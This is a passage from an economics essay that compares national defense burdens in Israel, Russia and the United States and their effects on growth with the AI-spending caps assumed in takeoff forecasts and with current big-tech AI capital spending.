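Most of Israel's public spending went to things other than defense. Public spending exceeded 70 percent of national income in the early 1980s, according to the Taub Center's *Fiscal Discipline Alongside Distorted Allocations Culminating in a Summer of Growing Unrest* (2011). Even if defense took 25 percent of national income, about 45 percent went to transfer payments (such as pensions and child allowances), subsidies, interest and civilian services. The economist Michael Bruno blamed the damage to growth and prices on an oversized government, and above all on its large, persistent deficits.

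Automatic indexing then kept inflation going. Wages and savings rose with prices, so each price increase soon led to another, which is how inflation could accelerate while the defense burden was falling.

Defense spending did much to create Israel's debt and large state budget of the mid-1970s, but it was probably not the main reason inflation got out of control afterward. Unlike the United States in the early 1950s, Israel tried to support a high defense burden and a generous welfare state at once, and it covered the budget shortfall with borrowing, aid and inflation.

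### The 1985 stabilization

From late 1984, the Israeli government, employers and unions agreed to a series of temporary restraints on wages and prices, known as package deals. The first slowed inflation quickly, which persuaded the parties to try more, according to the Bank of Israel's *Annual Report 1985*. But the deals did not fix the deficit, the underlying cause of the inflation.

In July 1985 the Israeli government adopted a much broader program, which American economists had helped to shape. The United States offered $1.5 billion in extra aid over two years. Herbert Stein, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, drafted ten points that leaked to the Israeli press. MERIP's *Israel's Economic Crisis* (1985) lists the main ones: freezing the exchange rate and all prices, ending the linking of wages to inflation, reducing the indexation of savings, limiting credit, and cutting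 $1.5 billion from a government budget of $22 billion.

The program brought inflation down to about 20 percent in 1986. According to the Bank of Israel's *The Public Sector*, domestic public spending fell by 5 percent of GNP from its 1980–84 average, and domestic revenue rose by 4 percent of GNP. The public sector had a surplus of 6 percent of GNP in 1986, but only about 1 percentage point of that was domestic. The rest came from the foreign side of the accounts, presumably in large part from American aid.

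Defense contributed less to the adjustment than the army's withdrawal from most of Lebanon in 1985 might suggest. The government pressed the army to spend less at home that year, but arms imports, which American aid financed, rose by 24 percent, and total military consumption did not fall as a share of GNP, according to the Bank of Israel. The aid let the government shift part of the cost abroad without buying fewer weapons.

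Peace and economic growth gradually brought Israel's defense burden down. After the 1979 peace treaty with Egypt, which had been Israel's most powerful enemy, defense spending leveled off while the economy kept growing. By 2016 the burden was 5.2 percent of GDP. The wars that began in 2023 pushed it up again, and SIPRI put it at 7.8 percent in 2025. *Israel's Defense Expenditure* (Even 2010) measures the burden by domestic defense consumption, which leaves out imported arms. That is a better guide to what Israelis give up, but it understates what their armed forces cost.

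### Russia since 2022

Russia's defense burden is only about half the Soviet one, but it has already strained the economy. The figures below come from *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (2026) by Julian Cooper, who also studied the Soviet defense industry. Civilian social policy is mainly federal support for pensions and benefits.

| Year | Defense burden, % of GDP | Real growth of military spending, % | GDP growth, % | Civilian social policy, % of GDP |
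|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.6 | −5.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 2022 | 4.8 | 30 | −1.4 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 19 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 7.2 | 38 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 2026 (budget) | 6.3 | −13 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The Russian defense minister gave a similar figure for 2025, 7.3 percent of GDP for the ministry alone, including about 5.1 percent of GDP for the war. Neither figure includes regional governments' payments to recruits, the wounded and the families of the dead, which came to about 1 trillion rubles, or another half a percent of GDP. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the government classifies almost four-fifths of its main defense budget.

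The cut planned for 2026 has not happened. Kluge (2026), in *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin's budget plans*, reported in September that spending had overrun the plan. Kolyandr (2026), in *Russia's 2027 Budget*, expected military spending in rubles to be higher in 2026 than in 2025. If it only matched the 2025 total of 16 trillion rubles, the burden would be about 6.8 percent of GDP, so the 2026 figure is probably 7 percent or more. That would put the average for the five years since the invasion at a little over 6 percent.

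Russia ran short of workers first. The army and the arms factories both needed men, and unemployment fell to about 2 percent. Part of the growth of more than 4 percent in 2023 and 2024 came from employing the last available workers, as in the United States during the Second World War. Employers then had to compete for workers, wages rose, and inflation reached 9.5 percent in 2024. In 2025 the head of VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, said publicly that large military spending was a cause of the inflation.

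The central bank responded by raising its key interest rate to 21 percent. Inflation slowed, but so did the economy, because private companies could not afford to borrow while the state kept buying weapons regardless of the rate. The bank cut the rate to 14 percent by the summer of 2026 and then stopped cutting, as Meduza's *Russia's central bank holds key rate at 14% for the first time since 2025* (2026) reported. Annual inflation was 6.8 percent in October, according to Xinhua's *Russian central bank keeps key rate unchanged at 14 pct* (2026).

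In the same month, Elvira Nabiullina (2026), the head of the central bank, forecast growth of only 0.5 to 1.0 percent for the year. Fewer companies reported staff shortages, and the timber and steel industries were releasing workers. The labor shortage is therefore easing partly because some civilian industries are contracting.

Russia has paid for part of the war from its savings. The National Welfare Fund, which holds past oil revenue, had liquid assets of 9.7 trillion rubles in February 2022, about 7 percent of the previous year's GDP. By November 1, 2026, they had fallen to 3.6 trillion, or 1.5 percent of GDP, according to Finance Ministry figures reported by the Russian journalist Kashevarova (2026). That would cover less than eight months of a deficit the size of 2025's. President Putin said in December that the fund would gain about 1 trillion rubles over 2026, as Smolentseva (2026)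 reported in the newspaper *Izvestia*. Even if all of that were liquid, it would replace only a sixth of the liquid assets the fund has lost.

Higher taxes and borrowing have covered much of the rest. The government planned a deficit of 0.5 percent of GDP for 2025 but ran one of 2.6 percent. For 2026 it planned 1.6 percent, and by September the finance minister was promising only that the deficit would not exceed 3 percent. *Russia's rising military spending has crowded out other expenditure and depleted its savings* (BOFIT, 2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, put the deficit at about 2 percent of GDP for January to October.

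Unlike the United States in the 1950s, Russia borrows at interest rates well above its growth rate. GDP in rubles grew by about 6 percent in 2025, while the government paid well over 10 percent interest on new loans. Russia can bear this for some time because its public debt is less than 20 percent of GDP. But the 2026 budget already set aside 3.9 trillion rubles for interest, almost a third as much as for its main defense heading.

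Much of the adjustment has come from cuts to household benefits. In the 2026 budget, spending on civilian social policy was about a quarter lower than in 2020 after inflation, a cut that Cooper thinks most Russians have not noticed. Parliament approved the 2027 budget on November 24, 2026, with 17.1 trillion rubles for defense and cuts of 3 percent in health care, 6 percent in social support and 8 percent in housing, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Duma approves 2027–29 budget with record military spending* (2026). Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026) reported that the government had earlier planned 13.5 trillion for defense in 2027. Including military pensions, the National Guard and similar items, the 2027 defense burden is between 7.5 and 8 percent of GDP.

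The burden persists because the government wants to continue the war and can still pay for it. The conflict with Iran raised oil prices in 2026, and oil exports have so far prevented a payments crisis like Britain's. Sanctions complicate comparison with other countries because they raise the cost of imported parts and slow growth regardless of arms spending. Still, Russia reached high interest rates and near-stagnation at a lower burden than the United States carried, with stable prices, through the 1950s. A state with costly credit, existing pension commitments and no idle workers may therefore run into trouble at a burden well below 10 percent of GDP.

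Ukraine's burden was far higher, at 40 percent of GDP in 2025 by SIPRI's estimate, but the country depends on foreign money to sustain it. The burden excludes foreign military aid, which according to BOFIT was worth roughly $60 billion in 2024, compared with about $65 billion for Ukraine's own military budget.

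## What military spending does to economic growth

The United States grew well in the 1950s with a defense burden of about 10 percent of GDP, while Russia came close to stagnation at about 7 percent. How military spending affects growth depends partly on the state of the economy and partly on what the spending displaces. A program that takes resources from investment reduces the economy's future capacity as well as the resources available today.

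### A basic estimate

Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion, and each extra $100 of capital adds $10 a year to output. The return on capital is then 10 percent. If a state program takes 5 percent of GDP that firms would have invested, the country ends the year with $50 billion less capital than it would have had. Output the next year is $5 billion lower, or 0.5 percent of GDP. In general:

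*loss of yearly growth = share of GDP taken from investment × return on capital*

An economy that would have grown by 3 percent a year therefore grows by 2.5 percent.

This yearly loss shrinks over time, because some of the missing capital would have worn out anyway and the rest matters less in a larger economy. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year and the economy grows by 3 percent, the yearly loss falls to less than a quarter of a percentage point by the tenth year. GDP is then about 3.5 percent below where it would have been. If the program never ended, the gap would level off at around 6 percent. These figures slightly understate the loss, because a smaller economy also has less to invest.

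If the whole 5 percent of GDP instead comes from household consumption, investment does not fall and the direct loss of growth is near zero. But if consumption was 65 percent of GDP, households lose about 8 percent of it for as long as the program lasts. Most programs draw on both investment and consumption. If one-fifth of the resources come from investment and the rest from consumption, annual growth falls by about 0.1 percentage points.

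The formula leaves out the effect of higher taxes on people's willingness to work and invest, and whatever the program itself adds to output, which could be large for AI. The loss is smaller where capital earns little, as in the Soviet Union of the early 1980s.

### Growth across countries

If defense spending slowed growth much, countries that cut it should have grown faster. Many people expected such a "peace dividend" after the Cold War. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki 2025), a survey for the Kiel Institute, a German economic research center, found little sign of one in the broad trends. The American defense burden fell from about 8 percent of GDP in the 1960s to less than 4 percent, but annual growth also fell, from roughly 4 percent to below 3. In the European Union the burden fell from 5 percent to below 1.5 percent, and growth from over 4 percent to about 2. These trends suggest that any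 benefit from the cuts was too small to outweigh the other forces slowing growth, though they don't show that the cuts themselves slowed it.

In the 1970s the economist Emile Benoit made the first well-known comparison between countries and found that those with the heaviest defense burdens also had the highest growth rates. Later researchers used other samples and methods and disagreed even on whether the effect was positive or negative. In a 1995 review of this work, Rati Ram called Benoit's result "fragile", but also thought it was hard to conclude that defense harmed growth overall.

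Knight, Loayza and Villanueva (1996), in *The Peace Dividend*, found clearer harm. They added military spending to a standard growth model and estimated it with data on many countries over time. They concluded that military spending slows growth by reducing investment and directing resources to less productive uses. The basic estimate measures the loss from reduced investment. Their simulations implied that military cuts would substantially raise the level of output in the long run.

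In *Military expenditure and economic growth*, Dunne and Tian (2013) surveyed nearly 170 works and concluded that newer studies, which used post-Cold War data, increasingly pointed to a negative effect on growth. In 2015 they found a negative effect themselves in data from 106 countries between 1988 and 2010. After SIPRI extended its military spending data, they repeated the test for 1960 to 2014 and again found a statistically significant negative effect. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect could still be small.

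Economists have also used meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. *Military expenditure and economic growth* (Alptekin and Levine, 2012) used 169 estimates from 32 studies, and its working-paper version reports a positive but very small combined effect. *Meta-analysis, military expenditures and growth* (Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt, 2019) covered a much larger set of studies and, according to Ilzetzki, found no relationship. In 2020, Dunne and R. P. Smith also found no relationship with growth, and none with investment.

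These mixed results are consistent with the basic estimate. Most countries' defense burdens differ by only a few percentage points. By the formula, a country that spends 4 percent of GDP on defense instead of 2 percent would grow 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly if the whole difference came out of investment, and 0.04 points more slowly if a fifth of it did. Growth rates differ between countries by several points for other reasons, so an effect this small is easy to miss. The evidence counts against great harm at ordinary burdens, but it cannot rule out a modest loss.

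### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Growth and military spending influence each other. Prosperity gives a government more revenue to spend on weapons, so a simple comparison can make military spending look good for growth. War makes it look bad for growth, because war raises military spending while destroying output. Growth also raises GDP, so a given level of military spending becomes a smaller share of it.

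The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to deal with these problems in a chapter of its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), using data on 164 countries since 1946. In the chapter's technical annex, *Defense Spending*, Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) tested whether past conditions predicted military spending. When government revenue was higher by 1 percent of GDP, defense spending the next year was higher by about 0.2 percent of GDP. An armed conflict on a country's own soil predicted an increase of more than 6 percent of GDP.

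The IMF economists counted a buildup when the two-year average of the defense burden rose by at least one percentage point. They found 215 buildups, 116 of them in peacetime. They estimated the effects on growth from the peacetime buildups, excluding fragile states and developing countries that depend on commodity exports. In this narrower sample, earlier growth and revenue no longer predicted when buildups began. They then used the language model GPT-5 to identify the cause of each peacetime buildup and checked its answers by hand, which left 59 with mainly foreign causes. Even these may not isolate the effect of military spending, because a foreign threat can also discourage investment.

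Burdens above 10 percent of GDP are even harder to study because they are rare. In 2024 only about 40 percent of countries spent even 2 percent of GDP on defense, and the average buildup in the IMF's study was 2.7 percentage points of GDP. Many countries that have passed 10 percent were at war, sold oil or received large amounts of foreign aid, so careful researchers either leave them out or struggle to separate the effect of the spending from everything else. The United States in the 1950s is one of the better cases, but it is a single country in an unusually good decade.

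Estimates of how defense burdens of 2 to 5 percent of GDP affect growth may be a poor guide to the effects of a burden of 10 or 15 percent. A small program can draw on spare workers and modest cuts in consumption, but a large one may run short of skilled labor, or have to take more from investment because voters will not accept further cuts in consumption. The loss of growth could then increase faster than the size of the program.

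### What happens to output in the short run

Studies of the United States give better evidence about the first few years of a buildup. They usually estimate a multiplier, which is the rise in GDP for each extra dollar of government purchases. American data are well suited to this because events abroad caused most large American military buildups, and the wars did not destroy American factories.

If other government purchases stay the same, any part of the program that higher output does not supply must come from private buyers at home or from the trade balance:

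*change in private spending and net exports = (multiplier − 1) × increase in military spending*

For an increase of 5 percent of GDP, this gives:

| Multiplier | Change in GDP, % | Change in private spending and net exports, % of initial GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | +5 | 0 |
| 2/3 | +3.3 | −1.7 |
| 0.6 | +3 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 |

With a multiplier between 0 and 1, extra military spending still raises GDP, but by less than the amount spent, so households, firms or foreign customers get less than before.

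Most estimates of the multiplier for the whole American economy are at or a little below 1. In 2011, Robert Barro and Charles Redlick estimated it at below 1, and Valerie Ramey estimated it at about 1. Firms and households often react before the government spends the money, so Ramey used the business press to date when people learned of each coming buildup. When Ramey and Sarah Zubairy later included the two world wars, the estimate fell to about two-thirds. Ilzetzki cites 0.6 as the lower bound in Ramey's 2019 review of the literature.

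Higher estimates tend to come from comparing regions. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson compared American states that received different amounts of military work and found a multiplier of 1.5. But all the states share one central bank and one federal tax system, so the comparison leaves out the higher interest rates and taxes that a national buildup can bring. The estimate is more useful for predicting how a contract affects a state's economy than for estimating the cost of a very large national program.

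In the American accounts for 1948 to 1989, the private share of output fell by about one percentage point for each point that defense gained. This does not show whether higher defense spending left private buyers with fewer goods. If the multiplier were exactly 1, they would keep the same amount of goods, but their share of the larger total would still fall by about 0.9 points for each point that defense gained. The accounts are too imprecise to distinguish 0.9 from 1.

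In the peacetime buildups the IMF studied, GDP rose to more than 3 percent above its usual path within about two years, which implies a multiplier somewhat above 1. The multiplier fell to about 1 when the economists used only buildups with foreign causes. In the annex, it is about 2 for buildups that permanently raised the defense burden, which the economists explain by noting that firms invest more when they expect orders to last. This figure is somewhat doubtful because the economists classified buildups as permanent based on spending over the following ten years. Countries whose economies did well were probably better able to keep spending, so growth may partly explain why their buildups lasted.

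Extra output in the first years is also a poor guide to later ones, because it comes partly from previously idle workers and factories. Researchers disagree about how much this slack matters. Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found larger multipliers when the economy was weak, while Ramey and Zubairy found that American military spending raised output no more in recessions than in booms.

Prices usually rise as well. After the peacetime buildups the IMF studied, consumer prices rose about 3.6 percent more than in other periods, an effect that faded within a few years. A moderate buildup can cause more lasting inflation when the government also expands civilian programs, as the United States did during the Vietnam War. President Johnson paid for both the war and new social programs, and inflation rose from below 2 percent at the start of the war to 6 percent by 1970. Ilzetzki notes that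 it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Pay, equipment and research

The effect of military spending on output depends on what the money buys. The IMF reports that about 80 percent of military spending among 35 members of NATO and the European Union goes to running costs such as pay and supplies. In the short run, this spending raises output more than buying equipment does, because soldiers and suppliers spend much of their income at home. The immediate effect of equipment is particularly small when the government buys it abroad. Research may do little for output this year but raise productivity for many years.

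Ilzetzki estimated that raising Europe's military spending from 2 to 3.5 percent of GDP would increase GDP by 0.9 to 1.5 percent. That is a multiplier of 0.6 to 1, so private spending and net exports would fall by no more than 0.6 percent of GDP. Output would grow less, and might shrink, if governments raised taxes immediately instead of borrowing. *Macroeconomic Impacts of EU Defense Spending* (Furceri, Juarros and colleagues, 2026), which covers 27 EU countries from 1989 to 2023, also found that defense spending raised output in the short term, with sizable benefits for neighboring countries.

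Ilzetzki estimates that a temporary increase in military spending of 1 percent of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a percent. Some of the gain comes from research, and some from learning by doing, as when a factory builds its hundredth aircraft for less than its first. If the same 1 percent of GDP came entirely out of investment for a year, the basic estimate is that output would fall by only 0.1 percent. On these figures, the productivity gain would more than make up for the lost capital.

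Such a gain depends on where the money goes. European governments buy nearly 80 percent of their military equipment from outside the EU, which means much of the learning takes place in foreign factories. A program ten times larger also seems unlikely to bring ten times the gain, because the number of able scientists and engineers grows slowly. A very large program would soon have to take them from civilian laboratories, as the Soviet military did.

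Evidence on military research supports part of this optimism. According to the IMF, Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico (2025) found that public research money in military budgets encourages innovation and private investment, with lasting effects on output. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2025) found that government spending on defense research draws in more private research rather than replacing what companies would have spent anyway. If companies respond this way, total research spending rises by more than the government spends.

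It is less clear that ordinary buildups have the same benefit. In the IMF's data, productivity rose within three years of a peacetime buildup, but most of this early gain came from using existing factories more fully. After adjusting for that, Balima and colleagues found a significant increase only about ten years after the buildup began. Many other things can affect productivity in ten years, so this is weaker evidence than the studies of research itself.

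Historians also disagree about how the Second World War affected productivity. Ilzetzki found in earlier work that American aircraft makers with more orders than they could fill became more productive, and that the gap between the best and worst plants narrowed. Alexander Field argued that the war effort directed resources to less productive firms. Both could be right if aircraft plants improved while the rest of the economy lost workers and materials to them.

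### How governments paid for buildups

How a government pays for a military buildup helps determine how much private investment the buildup displaces. IMF economists studied 4.6 million companies in 41 countries between 1995 and 2023, measuring how closely each company's investment followed its own cash earnings. The link matters because a company that cannot easily borrow has to invest out of what it earns. It weakened in buildups without rising public debt, probably because military orders made it easier for companies to raise money. It grew stronger when public debt rose, a sign that government borrowing was making credit scarcer for private firms. Borrowing may therefore raise output more at first while doing more harm to investment.

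Governments have usually borrowed to pay for military buildups. In the average buildup the IMF studied, deficits covered about two-thirds of the extra military spending, and public debt rose by about 7 percent of GDP within three years. Debt rose by about 14 percent of GDP in wartime buildups, while the debt ratio did not rise on average in peacetime ones.

In *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup*, Marzian and Trebesch (2025) identified 113 military buildups since 1870, excluding the two world wars. Governments paid for them with both borrowing and higher taxes, and relied more on borrowing for larger buildups. The Korean War was an important exception. The average American tax rate on capital income rose by more than 10 percentage points to 62 percent, and the rate on labor income rose from 16 to 20 percent. The economist Lee Ohanian calculated that Americans would have been better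 off if the government had borrowed more and spread the taxes over later years.

That argument is weaker for a program with no clear end. Borrowing for a short buildup avoids a sharp tax increase that the government would soon reverse, but if spending will stay high for ten years or longer, borrowing mostly postpones the tax increase and adds interest to it. Governments seem to have behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests. In the IMF's data, deficits covered all of the average temporary buildup in the first three years, while new revenue covered about half of the average permanent one.

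Researchers disagree about how much civilian programs lose during military buildups. *Guns and Butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2026) found little evidence of cuts in social spending across 114 buildups in 20 countries. Bolouri, Lohse and Qari studied 167 countries from 1817 to 2024 and found that larger buildups led to deeper cuts in civilian spending. Governments with low debt mainly borrowed, while those with high debt raised taxes and moved money from other parts of the budget. The wider range of countries may explain much of the difference between the studies, since poorer states often have less room to borrow. In about a quarter of the buildups the IMF studied, governments relied mainly on moving money within the budget, and spending outside defense and interest fell by more than 20 percent in real terms within three years.

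Tax increases have usually outlasted the buildups that prompted them. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025) reported that, more than ten years after a buildup began, tax revenue was still 20 to 30 percent above its original level and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher. Some revenue growth might have come anyway as states took on more tasks, but the pattern suggests that voters can get used to taxes they first accepted in an emergency. A government that has recently been through one buildup may therefore have less room to raise taxes for the next.

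### How long buildups lasted

The typical buildup in Marzian and Trebesch's 2025 study took five years and added about 1.5 percent of GDP to military spending. The IMF's average buildup lasted just over two and a half years. Most of this difference comes from how the two studies defined the end of a buildup. The IMF counted a buildup as over as soon as the defense burden fell, while Marzian and Trebesch waited for two years in a row without an increase. When the IMF economists applied a version of that rule to their own data, the average length rose to almost six years.

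Both measures show how long military spending kept rising as a share of GDP, but it can stay high long after it stops rising. The best evidence on how long it stays high is that in 112 of the IMF's 215 buildups, the burden was still above its starting level ten years later. Balima and colleagues classed these buildups as permanent, although some countries may have kept only a small part of the increase. The average permanent buildup was about 3 percent of GDP. The United States raised its burden by about three times that much between 1950 and 1953, and in 1960 it still retained nearly half of the increase.

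## Spending caps in AI forecasts and actual AI spending

Researchers who forecast AI progress have had to guess how much a society would spend on AI, mostly without looking to defense budgets. Their spending caps range from less than 1 percent of one country's GDP to 10 percent of the world's. Some caps apply to a single computation and others to all the computing hardware on Earth, so we have to convert them before comparing them.

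### Why a takeoff model needs a cap

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities and the economy change as AI approaches and passes human ability. Many of these models treat compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, as the main input. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used this formula:

*effective compute in the largest training run = software × compute per dollar × dollars spent*

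A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. "Software" measures how efficiently the algorithms use compute, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add up.

Governments and companies can raise spending faster than they can improve chips or algorithms, but they cannot spend more than the economy produces. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost doubles every two and a half years, then in about 37 years a run will cost more than today's American GDP. Spending growth has to slow long before that. The spending cap is the largest share of economic output that a forecast allows AI spending to reach.

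An example in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses growth rates from an earlier forecast. Spending, compute per dollar and software each grow by about 28 percent a year, so effective compute grows by 84 percent (these are continuous rates, so they can be added). Once spending reaches its cap, it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3 percent, and growth in effective compute falls to 59 percent. A ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute takes about 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one. Davidson's best guess was that AI would need an increase of this size to go from doing a fifth of human cognitive tasks to doing all of them.

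### Limits taken from the Manhattan and Apollo programs

The earlier forecast, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra known as Bio Anchors, estimated when someone could afford to train AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. It capped the cost of one training run at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

Cotra based the spending cap for the final training run on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon. These suggested that a government could spend about 0.75 percent of GDP a year for four years. Cotra raised this to 1 percent a year for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total, because such powerful AI would be worth more than those projects. Cotra also assumed that the whole project, including earlier experiments and staff, would cost five times as much as the final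 run, which leaves 1 percent of GDP for the run itself.

The cap therefore applies to a single payment for the run, while the project around it costs 1 percent of GDP every year for five years. The project's cumulative burden of 5 percent is far below the 108 percent that American defense took from 1951 to 1960. The megaprojects are also weak evidence of a true ceiling, because the United States was spending more than 7 percent of GDP on defense throughout the Apollo years. Cotra considered using a share of world output instead, but chose national GDP because it offered more historical comparisons.

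In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) used the same two precedents to estimate the size of a single American project that would take over private companies' AI resources. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP a year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. The budget of NASA, which ran Apollo, peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho did not predict such a project or treat these shares as the most the country could spend.

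They calculated that three years of spending at the Apollo level would pay for a training run about 10,000 times larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, about two years ahead of schedule. They also estimated that American companies would buy about $230 billion worth of chips a year over the same period without a national project. The government could therefore have sped up progress largely by pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway. By their estimate, pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

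Electricity seemed unlikely to stop the project. The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to install more gas-fired capacity than that in 2027. Berg and Ho did not account for how such large purchases would affect chip prices, and they noted that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

### Davidson's cap on all compute

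Davidson's cap applies to the whole world's annual spending on compute. It belongs to a scenario in which governments and large companies "wake up" to the prospect that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. They then expand chip production about as fast as they can, until spending on compute reaches 10 percent of gross world product (GWP), the combined output of all countries. Ten percent of GWP was about $10 trillion in 2023.

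Wages make up about 60 percent of GDP, so if AI did the work that human brains do now, the world might pay a similar share to rent the chips. Davidson lowered this share to 10 percent because running AI has other costs and because AI might earn less than the workers it replaces. He chose the size of that reduction by judgment.

The report is a draft and still has traces of an earlier 30 percent cap. The question "Why 30%?" directly follows the 10 percent figure, and a footnote uses 30 percent to calculate the most that one training run could cost. Davidson thought a single run could use at most about a tenth of the world's compute, which gives a limit of 3 percent of GWP, compared with 0.25 percent under Cotra's cap. With the 10 percent cap, the limit for one run is 1 percent of GWP, still about four times Cotra's.

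The choice between 10 and 30 percent probably made little difference to Davidson's results. In most simulations, AI could do virtually all cognitive tasks before spending reached even 10 percent of GWP. How fast chip production could grow mattered more, and Davidson did use military history to estimate that. In the Second World War, munitions output in the main countries mostly grew by 20 to 45 percent a year. Davidson gave this some weight, along with the growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the time it takes to build a chip factory, and settled on growth of 22 percent a year in the world's supply of AI chips. At that rate, growing from $550 billion, the whole chip industry's revenue at the time, to $10 trillion would take about 13 years. Davidson described such estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data."

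These forecasts are now outdated. Davidson estimated the entire AI chip market at about $20 billion a year and expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion.

### GATE, a model without a historical cap

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a model of AI and economic growth. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who divides world output among consumption, AI and other investment to maximize households' consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. The model does not use historical precedent to cap AI spending. The main limit is the cost of expanding quickly, since a country that tries to double its chip factories in one year pays more for each factory than if it built them more slowly.

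*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, under the GATE model's default settings, the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of gross world product. An earlier run, described in Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), gave 20 percent.

The result is so large mainly because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year. In the model, AI can eventually do all of that work, so the planner gains a great deal by reaching full automation sooner. As a rough illustration, if full automation is worth an extra $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion to get it six months sooner breaks even. The gain in the model is larger because automation also speeds up growth.

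Potlogea and Ho did not take GATE's figures literally. The model's standard settings imply that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. It also assumes that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. They tried two changes that make investment less attractive. Letting AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely affected the 2025 investment figure. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks lowered it to about 15 percent of GWP, still far above actual spending. They suggested several other explanations for the gap, including fear of regulation and taxes, but could not say which mattered most. They still took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI.

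The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of technology but said that little can be inferred about policy from a planner's choice unless the model also includes taxes and subsidies. Golub added that AI research can do harm, for example through weapons or political instability, which neither the planner nor a private company would take into account. The right level of spending could then be lower than the model implies.

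The planner is the weakest part of the model when applied to a state program, because it can move a quarter of world output into AI without raising taxes, issuing bonds or facing an election. The $25 trillion therefore estimates what might be worth spending under very favorable assumptions and does not measure what a government could raise.

### What reducing the risk could be worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also asked how much spending would be worthwhile, but on making AI safer rather than building it. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over twenty years, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified.

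The 5 percent figure depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk. If the program removed only half of the risk, it would be worth only half as much. Jones modeled this and found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in most scenarios, even without counting the welfare of future generations. Jones also noted that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. That is a useful precedent for the public's willingness to pay, although the pandemic was an immediate danger and the loss was brief.

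The table converts these estimates to dollars, assuming an American GDP of $31.5 trillion in 2026 and the modelers' round figure of $100 trillion for world output.

| Source | What it covers | Limit or estimate | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | One training run | 1% of US GDP, once | $315 billion |
| Cotra, implied | One project | 1% of US GDP a year for five years | $315 billion a year |
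| Berg and Ho | One US project | 0.4–0.8% of US GDP a year | $126–252 billion a year |
| Davidson, implied | One training run | 1% of GWP, once | $1 trillion |
| Davidson | All compute worldwide | 10% of GWP a year | $10 trillion a year |
| Potlogea and Ho | All AI investment worldwide | No cap; best level of 24% of GWP in 2025 | $25 trillion |
| Jones | Reducing AI risk in the US | No cap; 1–5% of US GDP a year justified | $315 billion–$1.6 trillion a year |

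### What companies are spending

Private companies have paid for nearly all of the AI buildout so far. The figures below come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Share of US GDP, % | Share of US private fixed investment, % |
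|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4 | 13.7 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4 | 19.2 |

The shares are approximate because the totals include spending on data centers outside the United States and on warehouses and offices, but leave out smaller companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, which added about $38 billion in 2025. For comparison, spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP.

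The companies have raised their spending plans since Wachter and Wachter wrote in June. By the end of October, the four largest expected to spend between $720 and $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Oracle's $65 billion brings the total to about $800 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald expects their spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

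*AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes a longer forecast from a Brookings Institution paper. In the paper's central case, American spending on AI infrastructure, including power systems, averages 3.63 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032. The cumulative burden over those eight years would be about 29 percent of a year's GDP, a little over a quarter of the ten-year American defense burden of the 1950s.

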